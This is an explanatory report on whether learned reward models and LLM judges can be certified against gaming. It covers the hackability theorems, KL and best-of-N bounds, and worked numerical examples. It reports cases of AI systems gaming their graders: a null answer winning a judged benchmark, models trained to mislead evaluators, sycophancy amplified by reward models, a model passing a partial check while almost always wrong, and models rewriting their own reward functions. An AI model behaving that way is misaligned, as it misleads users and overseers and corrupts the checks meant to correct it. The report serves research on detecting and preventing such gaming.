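# Certifying that a learned reward model or auto-grader is not being gamed

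## What it would mean to certify a learned grader

A learned grader is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers use such graders because people cannot mark every answer that a language model produces in training or testing. They use the scores to train a system to produce higher-scoring outputs more often, to choose one of several answers for a user, or to rank systems on a benchmark. A system optimised for the score may produce outputs that the grader rates highly but that are no better than before, or are worse. Researchers call this gaming, or reward hacking.

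Certifying a grader would mean guaranteeing, under stated conditions, that gaming stays below a stated amount. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), seeks guarantees of this kind by inviting work that would prove when AI agents cannot game their rewards.

### Policies and graders

A policy is a system that produces outputs, described by the probability it gives to each output for each prompt. A language model is a policy because it assigns some probability to every possible answer to a question, and sampling twice may give two different answers. The base policy is the policy before anyone optimises it against the grader. Developers have usually trained or checked the grader on the base policy's outputs.

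The usual grader in training is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. Developers mostly train it on comparisons, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* where two models answer a question about who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

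To turn many such choices into a scoring rule, the standard method assumes that each output has a hidden quality r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference in quality:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. Two outputs of equal quality split the votes evenly, and if their quality differs by 2, the better one gets 88% of the votes. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the parameters until the formula makes the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted votes.

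A language model can also act as a judge without any such fitting, if its user gives it instructions or a marking rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes the use of such judges in benchmarks and as a source of training rewards. The term "learned grader" covers both reward models and judges, but not unit tests or proof checkers, which apply fixed rules and can have gaps of their own. The true reward is the quality that the developers want the grader to measure.

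### How optimisation puts pressure on a grader

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, then train the policy to earn higher scores from it. Because the reward model is imperfect, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the new policy makes each output than the base policy did. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. A policy that makes each of its outputs ten times more probable than the base policy did has a divergence of about 2.3.

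The ideal policy for this penalised problem multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this form to study what training amplifies. The number β measures optimisation pressure. It grows as the penalty weakens, and a larger β shifts more probability to the outputs the grader scores highest.

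Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy produces N outputs for a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger N puts more optimization pressure on the grader. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL divergence between the best-of-N policy and the base policy is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, a formula that earlier papers had treated as exact. The formula can give a value far above the true divergence. If the base policy has only two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

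Benchmarks put less direct pressure on a grader. Developers may never train on a benchmark's grader, but a high ranking has promotional value, so they have a reason to keep whatever raises the score. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every instruction could reach a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, even after the benchmark's correction for answer length.

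Some optimisation against a learned grader is useful. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained policies against one reward model with varying strength and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. The turning point depends on the grader. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making outputs longer, whereas training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths much more stable.

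### What counts as gaming

Gaming a grader means raising its score without raising the true reward. An exploit is an output that the grader scores far above its true reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces a clear example from Atari games, in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. During training, the reward model's score rose while the actual game score fell sharply.

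An output can be strange without being an exploit. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke professional conventions and turned out to be brilliant. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) places this move alongside cases in which a system satisfied its objective as written but not its intended purpose, and attributes both to the same optimisation process. A detector of unusual outputs would flag both, and telling them apart requires knowing the true reward.

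Terms for gaming vary. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reserves "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and uses "specification gaming" when a finished model exploits a flaw in its assigned task. Both count as gaming when a learned grader supplies the score.

Random error is a different problem from gaming. If a judge's scores contain noise unrelated to anything in the output, best-of-N will favour outputs whose noise happened to be high, and the winner's score will overstate its quality. A second, independent scoring would remove the excess, and training could not teach a policy to produce such outputs, because nothing in the text distinguishes them. But noise does reduce the improvement gained from selection. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge choose among four answers to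 each of 5,000 prompts. Nobody had gamed the judge, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, yet it captured only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were bad. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and two thirds of the comparisons were ties.

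Real graders' errors are seldom purely random. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two kinds of judge and found that, on criteria with graded levels, they agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Passing uncertain cases from one judge to another gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, because the second judge was mostly wrong on the same cases. A policy can learn to exploit recurring errors like these.

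Tampering bypasses the grader's judgement. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines it as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and excludes gaming. An agent might rewrite the code that computes the reward, corrupt the information that reaches it, or interfere with the feedback that trains it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that a better reward model solves gaming in principle, while tampering calls for more secure software and hardware. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), language models that Denison and colleagues trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions, though in under 1% of held-out trials and under artificial conditions. A guarantee about a grader's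 scores has to assume that the grader still runs as its developers wrote it.

A grader is hardest to classify when it has learned exactly what its annotators taught it and the annotators were wrong. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N selection raised the rate of agreement on those prompts and lowered it on the rest. Their mathematical analysis assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons, so more data from the same annotators would not remove the bias it derives. Checking that annotators agree may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who label under the same conditions can share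 a bias.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities that are often all called "reward": whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and how the automatic reward used in training scores it. They trained models on question answering and programming, then gave evaluators three minutes per question or ten minutes per program. After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 points in one of the question-answering set-ups and 18 in programming. This training worked if the true reward is the evaluators' approval, but if the true reward is correctness, the model gamed both its grader and the evaluators.

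### The five parts of a certificate

A certificate for a learned grader must specify in advance a bound on gaming, a policy class, a list of assumptions, a confidence level and a standard of truth.

The bound is the most gaming the certificate allows, for instance that an optimised policy's true reward will fall no more than 0.05 below the base policy's. Without a number, a grader could be called "resistant to gaming" whether optimising against it lowers a policy's true reward by 1% or by 90%.

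The policy class is the set of policies for which the bound holds, such as every best-of-N policy with N up to 100, or every policy within a given KL divergence of the base policy. The formal definition of a hackable grader, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes from Skalse and colleagues, also applies only relative to a set of policies. If a claim names no class, it may hold only for the base policy, before any optimisation.

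Whether the guarantee holds in use depends on assumptions, such as that the prompts resemble those in the test, or that the grader stays fixed and nobody tampers with it. If the author doesn't state these assumptions, no counterexample can refute the guarantee, because the author can always say that an unstated assumption was violated.

A certificate needs a confidence level whenever its evidence comes from a sample. Without one, finding no failures in ten outputs would support the same claim as finding none in ten million. Liu and colleagues describe recent safety work that aims to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the rate of harmful responses stays below a target.

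The standard of truth is the judgement, from a specified person or group, or the measurement that defines the true reward. AISI separates errors in human labels from errors a reward model makes when it generalises from those labels. Comparing the model with fresh labels from the same people can expose only the generalisation errors. If a certificate omits the standard, a grader that has learned its annotators' mistakes will pass every check those annotators carry out.

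### A grader that is right 99.9% of the time

An invented example shows why ordinary accuracy cannot replace these parts. Suppose scores and true rewards run from 0 to 1. On 99.9% of the base policy's outputs, the grader is exactly right and gives no score above 0.9. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, which the grader scores 1.0 although their true reward is 0. The squared error is 1 on the exploits and 0 on the other outputs, so the mean squared error is 0.001. Two outputs drawn at random include an exploit about 0.2% of the time, so the grader ranks at least 99.8% of pairs correctly.

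Best-of-N selects an exploit whenever at least one appears among the N draws, because an exploit outscores every ordinary output. If exploits make up 0.1% of outputs on every prompt, the chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Chance of returning an exploit | Highest possible average true reward | Upper bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.89 | 1.4 |
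| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.33 | 5.9 |

The grader is the same in every row, but the policy has moved towards outputs with little coverage, meaning that the base policy gave them little probability. Training has the same effect. If every ordinary output scored 0.9, then under the formula for the ideal trained policy, exploits would make up half of all outputs at a β of about 69, or at a lower β if the ordinary outputs scored less.

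The accuracy figure also does not determine how often best-of-N returns an exploit. Suppose that exploits, instead of being spread evenly, are the only possible outputs on one prompt in a thousand and never occur on the others. The grader is still right on 99.9% of outputs, but best-of-N now returns an exploit 0.1% of the time, whatever N is. At N = 1,000, the same accuracy is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.1% if exploits are concentrated in this way and 63% if they are spread evenly.

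A tester might also miss the exploits. If 0.1% of outputs are exploits, a random sample of 500 contains none 61% of the time. The tester would need to see about 3,000 outputs without an exploit to conclude, with 95% confidence, that exploits make up less than 0.1% of the base policy's outputs. That conclusion would support a modest certificate that best-of-N from this base policy, with N no larger than 10, returns an exploit at most 1% of the time. The certificate would apply only to prompts like those in the sample, and only by the standard of whoever checked the outputs. The same sample would not support a 1% limit at N = 1,000.

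Actual reward models are much less accurate than this one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 of them, mostly on picking the one correct answer out of four, and the best averaged 84.1%. They found the benchmark useful for predicting performance in best-of-N selection, but less useful for predicting training results, which could drop sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. Part of the reason may be the choice of outputs used to measure accuracy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmarks often use outputs from other systems, whereas in training the reward model scores only what the current policy produces. High accuracy on ordinary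 outputs is useful, but it is not enough to certify a reward model.

The evidence that might certify a learned grader, fully or in part, comes from mathematical proofs, test design, certificates computed for a particular grader or policy, experiments that deliberately optimise against a grader, graders' own uncertainty estimates, audits with trusted labels, and records of real training runs and evaluations.

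## Proofs about graders that no policy can game

The strongest possible certificate would set the bound on gaming at zero for every policy, so that a rise in a policy's average score could never come with a fall in its true reward, however hard the developers optimised. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, on the class of all policies, an imperfect grader can have this property only if it gives every policy the same average score, or if every policy has the same average true reward. On some smaller classes, other imperfect graders can have it too.

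### When two rewards disagree about policies

The definition compares two rewards, R₁ and R₂, by how they rank policies. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under each. The rewards are hackable on a policy class if the class contains two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on that class. When R₁ is a grader's score and R₂ is the true reward, a reversed pair means that a developer could raise the average score by replacing π with π′ and get worse outputs. The definition allows ties, so a grader can still be unhackable if it gives two policies the same average score when one is better, or different averages when they are equally good.

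Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for an uninteresting reason, because the two are equivalent or one is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent on a class of policies if they rank the policies in the same order, including ties. A reward is trivial on a class if every policy in it earns the same average, as with a grader that gives every output 7 out of 10. Developers can't use a trivial grader to improve a policy, even though no policy can game it. They want a grader that overlooks some differences between policies, never ranks a worse policy above a better one, and still rewards improvement.

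Two ordinary functions can differ in which numbers they treat as equal without ever putting a pair of numbers in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary by Skalse, gives the example of max(0, x), which is flat for negative numbers, and tanh(x), which rises everywhere. Average rewards are more constrained because they are linear.

### Visit counts

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of states, in each of which the policy chooses an action. Later rewards usually count for less: a reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy's visit count for a state and an action, F(s, a), is the expected number of times that it takes the action in that state, with later visits discounted in the same way. The policy's average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times visit count:

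J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The policy affects only the visit counts, so if one policy's counts lie halfway between those of two others, its average reward does too.

When a language model answers a single prompt and the whole answer is treated as one action, the visit counts are the probabilities of the answers. With many prompts, each answer's probability is weighted by how often its prompt occurs.

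### Mixing the best policy with the worst

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, which can depend on earlier events as well as the current state. Such a policy can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose that two nontrivial rewards are unhackable on the class of all non-stationary policies.

Some policy must then be best under both rewards. Otherwise the best policy under R₁ and the best under R₂ would form a reversed pair. For the same reason, some policy must be worst under both. A mixture can follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst policy otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture's average reward rises linearly from the lowest possible value to the highest under both rewards.

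Any other policy π therefore earns the same as some mixture under R₁, and the same as some mixture under R₂. Suppose the matching values of λ are 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture with λ = 0.5 then earns less than π under R₁ and more than π under R₂, so the pair is reversed. Whenever the two values differ, any λ between them gives a reversed pair, so the values must be equal for every policy. Both rewards therefore place each policy at the same point between worst and best, so they are equivalent.

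This argument applies directly to single answers from a language model, because averaging two models' answer probabilities gives another policy. Equivalence then requires the grader's score to equal the true reward times a positive constant shared by all prompts, plus an amount that can depend on the prompt but not on the answer.

A grader can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be hackable. Suppose poor, decent and excellent answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and a grader scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that always gives decent answers has an average score of 0.9 and an average true reward of 0.5. A policy that gives excellent answers 80% of the time and poor ones 20% of the time averages 0.8 on both. The first policy therefore gets the higher score despite having the lower true reward.

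### Stationary policies

A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so its choice cannot depend on an earlier coin toss. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent in a hallway. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means picking one direction at random and keeping to it, but averaging the two policies' action probabilities makes the agent choose again at every step. The averaged policy generally has different visit counts from the mixture, so the simple proof fails.

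Skalse and colleagues use geometry in their general proof. A policy class contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy with similar enough action probabilities. They proved that the visit counts of these neighbouring policies also fill a region with volume, so a small step in any possible direction from one policy's counts leads to the counts of another policy in the class.

For any policy inside this region, the visit counts that earn the same average reward form a flat surface through it, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other. Each of the two rewards has its own surface. If the surfaces cross, some nearby points lie on the better side of one and the worse side of the other. Because the region has volume, at least one of those points belongs to a policy in the class, and that policy forms a reversed pair with the first. A reversed pair also exists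 if the surfaces coincide but their better sides face opposite ways. Unhackable rewards must therefore share both the surface and the better side. Because average reward is linear in visit counts, two rewards that rank policies the same way around one policy do so across the whole class.

This is the paper's Theorem 1. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable relative to each other on a class of policies that contains an open set, they are equivalent on that class. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, but it makes no assumptions about how the environment responds to the actions.

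### Nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The result about reversed pairs still holds after excluding the bad or erratic policies that no competent training method would produce. Skalse and colleagues considered two ways of excluding them. One keeps only policies whose average reward is within some ε of the best possible. The other keeps only policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ, where δ is below 1. Both classes still contain an open set, so their Corollary 2 applies.

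An invented example has both properties. Three answers, A, B and C, have grader scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and true rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5. Both the grader and the true reward rank A highest.

| Policy | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| A 92% of the time, C 8% | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Both policies score within 0.1 of the maximum and give one answer at least 90% of the time. They are almost the same, but the grader ranks them in the wrong order because of an error that affects only the rare answers.

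Keeping a policy near a base policy, for example with a strict KL penalty, cannot make an imperfect grader unhackable either. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* points out that the set of policies sufficiently close to a given policy also contains an open set. So does the set of policies within a fixed KL divergence of a base policy that gives every output some probability. A strict KL penalty may still limit how much true reward a policy loses.

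### The cleaning robot

Finite classes of policies are different. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies. A policy's reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

Suppose the owner values the rooms equally, so the true rewards are (1, 1, 1), but the robot's reward leaves out the kitchen and is (1, 1, 0). This proxy, meaning the reward that stands in for the true one, is unhackable on the eight policies. If one policy beats another on the proxy, it does so by at least 1. The kitchen is worth only 1, so including it can make the two policies' true totals equal but can't reverse their order. Leaving out the bedroom as well gives (1, 0, 0), which is hackable. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning only the other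 two rooms scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and 2.

A proxy can also ignore differences in value. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1.5, 2), a proxy of (1, 1, 1) is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together get a higher proxy reward than the kitchen (2 versus 1) but a lower true reward (2.5 versus 3). Whether an omission is safe depends on the sizes of the true rewards, which the designer may not know.

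All these safe cases assume that the robot never randomises. Return to true rewards of (1, 1, 1) and the proxy (1, 1, 0), and let the robot choose its rooms by chance:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean attic and bedroom with probability 0.6, otherwise nothing | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Clean attic and kitchen | 1 | 2 |

The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher. The same reversal occurs if the first policy cleans with any probability strictly between 0.5 and 1. Language models normally sample their answers, so they resemble the randomising robot.

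### Finite policy classes

The robot's safe proxies are examples of a general result, Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrected. The corrected theorem applies to any finite class of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. For every reward on such a class, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

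To prove this, we gradually change the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict ranking of two policies. Average rewards change continuously along the way, so two policies must tie before they swap places. We stop at the first new tie. The reward at that point ties two policies that the true reward ranks strictly, but it doesn't reverse any ranking. We also need this reward to be nontrivial, which we can ensure by choosing a path that avoids all the trivial rewards. Such a path exists because the set of trivial rewards is too small to block every path.

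The original theorem required only that two policies in the class have different visit counts. But if all the visit counts lie on a line, average reward can only rise along the line, fall along it or stay flat. Two rewards that rise in the same direction are equivalent, two that rise in opposite directions are hackable, and a flat one is trivial, so no interesting case remains. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, so the original theorem fails even for a class of two policies.

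Theorem 3 concerns when a reward has a simplification, which is a reward that keeps all the existing ties, adds at least one new tie and reverses no ordering. For the fixed choices of rooms, (1, 1, 1) is a simplification of (1, 1.5, 2). The proxy (1, 1, 0) is not a simplification of the true reward (1, 1, 1), although the two are unhackable, because it breaks the tie between the bedroom and the kitchen.

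A new tie between two policies can force ties between others. If cleaning all three rooms is worth no more than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, the attic's reward must be zero, so any two choices that differ only in the attic also tie. Skalse and colleagues also examined a task with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict orders of these policies, and any reward that ties three of them also ties the fourth.

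The theorem turns this into a count. Let d be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, and k the number of those directions along which existing ties hold the reward constant. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when k is at most d − 2. The published condition wrongly allows k to be one larger, because it counts the dimensions of the visit counts themselves instead of the differences between them. It therefore implies that a non-trivial simplification exists for any two policies with different values, although the only new tie available would make the reward trivial.

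A guarantee over a finite class of policies may cover very little. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* applies the definition to a class of two policies, the best policy for its repaired reward and a reference policy, and concludes that the reward is not hackable. This shows only that the repaired reward does not rank those two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

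### Imperfect world models

Some agents learn or plan inside a world model, a learned predictor of how the environment responds to their actions. The reward may then be correct while the predictions are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

The earlier proof does not carry over, because average reward is linear in the reward but not in the environment's transition probabilities. The new proof instead uses how average reward changes as the policy changes. If a small change raises one average and lowers the other, the policies on either side of it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in an open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere. A world model is therefore exploitable on any class that contains an open set, unless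 it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two rankings is trivial. Theorem 1 on rewards follows as a special case.

Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. The paper constructs three policies that every world model ranks in the same order, so no model can differ from reality without being exploitable. The missing guarantee doesn't matter in that example, because every world model ranks the policies correctly.

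The paper also derives a bound on the size of reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the world model is never off by more than δ in the probability of any event at the next step. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. Then the model and reality cannot reverse two policies with both gaps larger than

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

With δ = 0.01 and h = 10, this is about 0.83 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With h = 100, it is about 50 out of 100. An error of one percentage point per step therefore gives a useful guarantee for short tasks but a weak one for long tasks. The paper constructs an example that reaches this bound, so no general bound based on h and δ alone could be tighter.

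### Objections to the definition

The definition is symmetric, so it counts policies with a low score and a high true reward as well as policies with a high score and a low true reward. Skalse and colleagues accept that the first kind is often harmless. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, though that policy would form a reversed pair with ordinary dishwashing. But they argue that simple policies with low scores and high true rewards do matter. Training may pass through them early, while the true reward is still rising, and this could lead people to trust a grader that later fails. Considering only sequences of policies with rising scores wouldn't change the definition, because any reversed pair is already such a sequence when ordered from lower to higher score.

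The definition of Skalse and colleagues also doesn't distinguish small reversals from disastrous ones. A grader that scores decent answers slightly too high and one that rewards the worst answers are both hackable under it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". They add that a reward equal to the negative of the true reward was never a reasonable proxy, so the harm from optimising it is arguably not reward hacking. They instead define gaming relative to a base policy.

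Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals in which the true rewards differ by less than some ε. The same reasoning as for world models gives a simple guarantee of this kind. If a grader is never wrong by more than c on any output, it cannot reverse two policies whose true rewards and grades both differ by more than c. But this bound must hold on every output, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases a proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In the invented case of the grader that is right 99.9% of the time, c is 1, the whole range of the scores, so the guarantee rules out no reversals.

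A third complaint is that the definition doesn't account for which policies training would reach. Skalse and colleagues left this out deliberately. Reinforcement learning with neural networks is poorly understood, often stops short of the best policy and sometimes improves suddenly, so they did not want a guarantee that depended on the path training takes. They suggest that later work could weight reversals by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them, and they state that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

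### When training reaches a reversal

The grader that scores poor, decent and excellent answers 0, 0.9 and 1 is hackable, but best-of-N selection cannot game it. The highest-scoring of N answers is also truly the best, so the average true reward never falls as N grows. It also never falls for the ideal KL-penalised policy as β increases, because a larger β moves probability from worse answers to better ones. The grader still ranks some pairs of policies in the wrong order, but neither method moves from the better policy in such a pair to the worse one.

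*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies when training does make that move. Its grader is an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and rejects the rest. A correct answer never scores below a wrong one, so no two single answers are in reversed order, but as with the robot, reversals appear once policies randomise. A policy that always gives a wrong but accepted answer is accepted 100% of the time and never correct, while a policy that gives a correct answer half the time and a rejected answer otherwise is accepted 50% of the time and correct 50% of the time.

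Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) is the share of correct answers. If p rises from 0.60 to 0.70 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.45, correct answers fall from 42% to 38.5%. Moya and colleagues proved that, in an idealised form of training with exact, continuous updates, such a reversal occurs if and only if at some moment

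p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

The left side is the correctness lost as wrong answers make up a larger share of accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more answers.

Whether training makes answers more correct can depend on the starting policy. In the simulations, correctness and acceptance both rose when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and when 50% were wrong, it fell throughout. Wrong answers that pass the check influence training in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share can lead the policy to produce even more of them.

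Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. They had designed the task to make gaming easy and first trained the model to copy the hint some of the time. The result shows that ordinary training can produce a severe reversal, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

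Other errors make little difference. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. They proved that if the grader is wrong only about outputs that are improbable at the start, training on the grader gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. However, the initial probability that the guarantee allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training, and the guarantee does not cover best-of-N selection.

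A grader's error can help training. Training moves probability to answers that score above the current average, and faster to answers that are already common. A common but mediocre answer can therefore gain probability that should go to a rare excellent one. Shang and colleagues proved that this can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, and that a grader which wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score can speed up the growth in true reward. Such a grader may be better to train on than the true reward even if it is hackable.

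### What follows for language models

Theorem 1 rules out a certificate with a bound of zero for any useful but imperfect grader if the policy class includes all policies, or all policies near a base policy. More data or a larger reward model might make the reversals smaller or harder to reach, but would remove them only if the scores became an exact rescaling of the true reward.

The theorem does not directly apply to a particular neural network, because the policies that the network can represent are too thin a subset of all possible policies to contain an open set. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens, while a network with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers to adjust. In practice, this gap gives little protection against gaming. If, at even one setting of the parameters, the direction of change that raises the score fastest differs from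 the one that raises the true reward fastest, some small change raises the score and lowers the true reward. A developer can also create the mixtures that the simpler proof needs by sending each prompt at random to one of two models.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The first claim is well supported, but the second does not follow from it, because a grader that ranks every answer correctly can be hackable and still safe to optimize. Their practical advice, which does not depend on that inference, is to use a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy itself before deployment.

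The theorems leave room for narrower certificates. For example, the best-of-N policies with N up to 100 form a finite class, and a particular grader may be unhackable on it. This holds if the true reward never falls as N and the average score rise together. Trusted labels could help to check this. A certificate can also allow some loss of true reward and limit its size. This requires knowing how far a policy can move from the base policy, and how wrong the grader is about the outputs that the policy then favours.

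## Bounds on the loss when a policy stays near the base policy

A grader that ranks some policies wrongly may still be safe to optimise a little, because developers have checked it on the base policy's outputs and a lightly optimised policy produces similar ones. The safe amount of optimisation depends on how accurate the grader is on the base policy's outputs and how much probability the new policy shifts to outputs that the base policy rarely produces. Several research groups have derived quantitative bounds from this idea.

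### Gaming measured from the base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues call a grader a proxy for the true reward if its scores have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the base policy's outputs. Gaming occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy. A proxy may be wrong by any amount on outputs the base policy never produces.

They tested the definition in five settings. In a traffic simulator, the true reward was short commutes and the proxy was average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on the proxy made self-driving cars block an on-ramp, so cars already on the highway moved fast while those on the ramp waited indefinitely. In a language-model setting, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. Unrestrained training lowered the average true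 reward from 16.4 to 9.2. In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and unrestrained training then lowered the true reward below its starting level.

The threshold is lenient. If a policy's true reward rises by 2 points early in training and then falls by 1.9, the policy has not gamed the proxy in this sense, even though it has lost almost all of its improvement.

### What a correlation guarantees

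Let S be an output's score and T its true reward, both measured in standard deviations from their averages over the base policy's outputs. On those outputs, S − rT has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy changes the probability of each output y from π₀(y) to π(y), and the chi-squared divergence measures the size of the change:

χ² = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y)

It is zero if nothing changes, and very large if the new policy favours outputs that were very improbable.

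The new policy's average of S − rT is the sum of (S − rT) × (π − π₀) over all outputs. To bound it, write each term as (S − rT)√π₀ times (π − π₀)/√π₀. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, which here are 1 − r² and χ². The average of S under the new policy is the gain in score and the average of T is the gain in true reward, so

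score gain − r × true gain ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²).

Rearranging gives the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues:

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

A worse grader gives a weaker guarantee even though the bound divides by r, because the score gain can never exceed √χ². The largest gain the bound can guarantee is therefore 0.63√χ² when r is 0.9, and 0.27√χ² when r is 0.5.

Best-of-N selection is a good test case because its divergence has a formula. If no two outputs tie, best-of-N multiplies an output's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is the share of the base policy's outputs that score lower. Averaging the square of this factor and subtracting 1 gives χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). The table applies the bound to normally distributed scores with r = 0.9 and lists all gains in standard deviations.

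| N | Score gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Exact worst case | True gain if errors are also normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 24.3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 2.02 |
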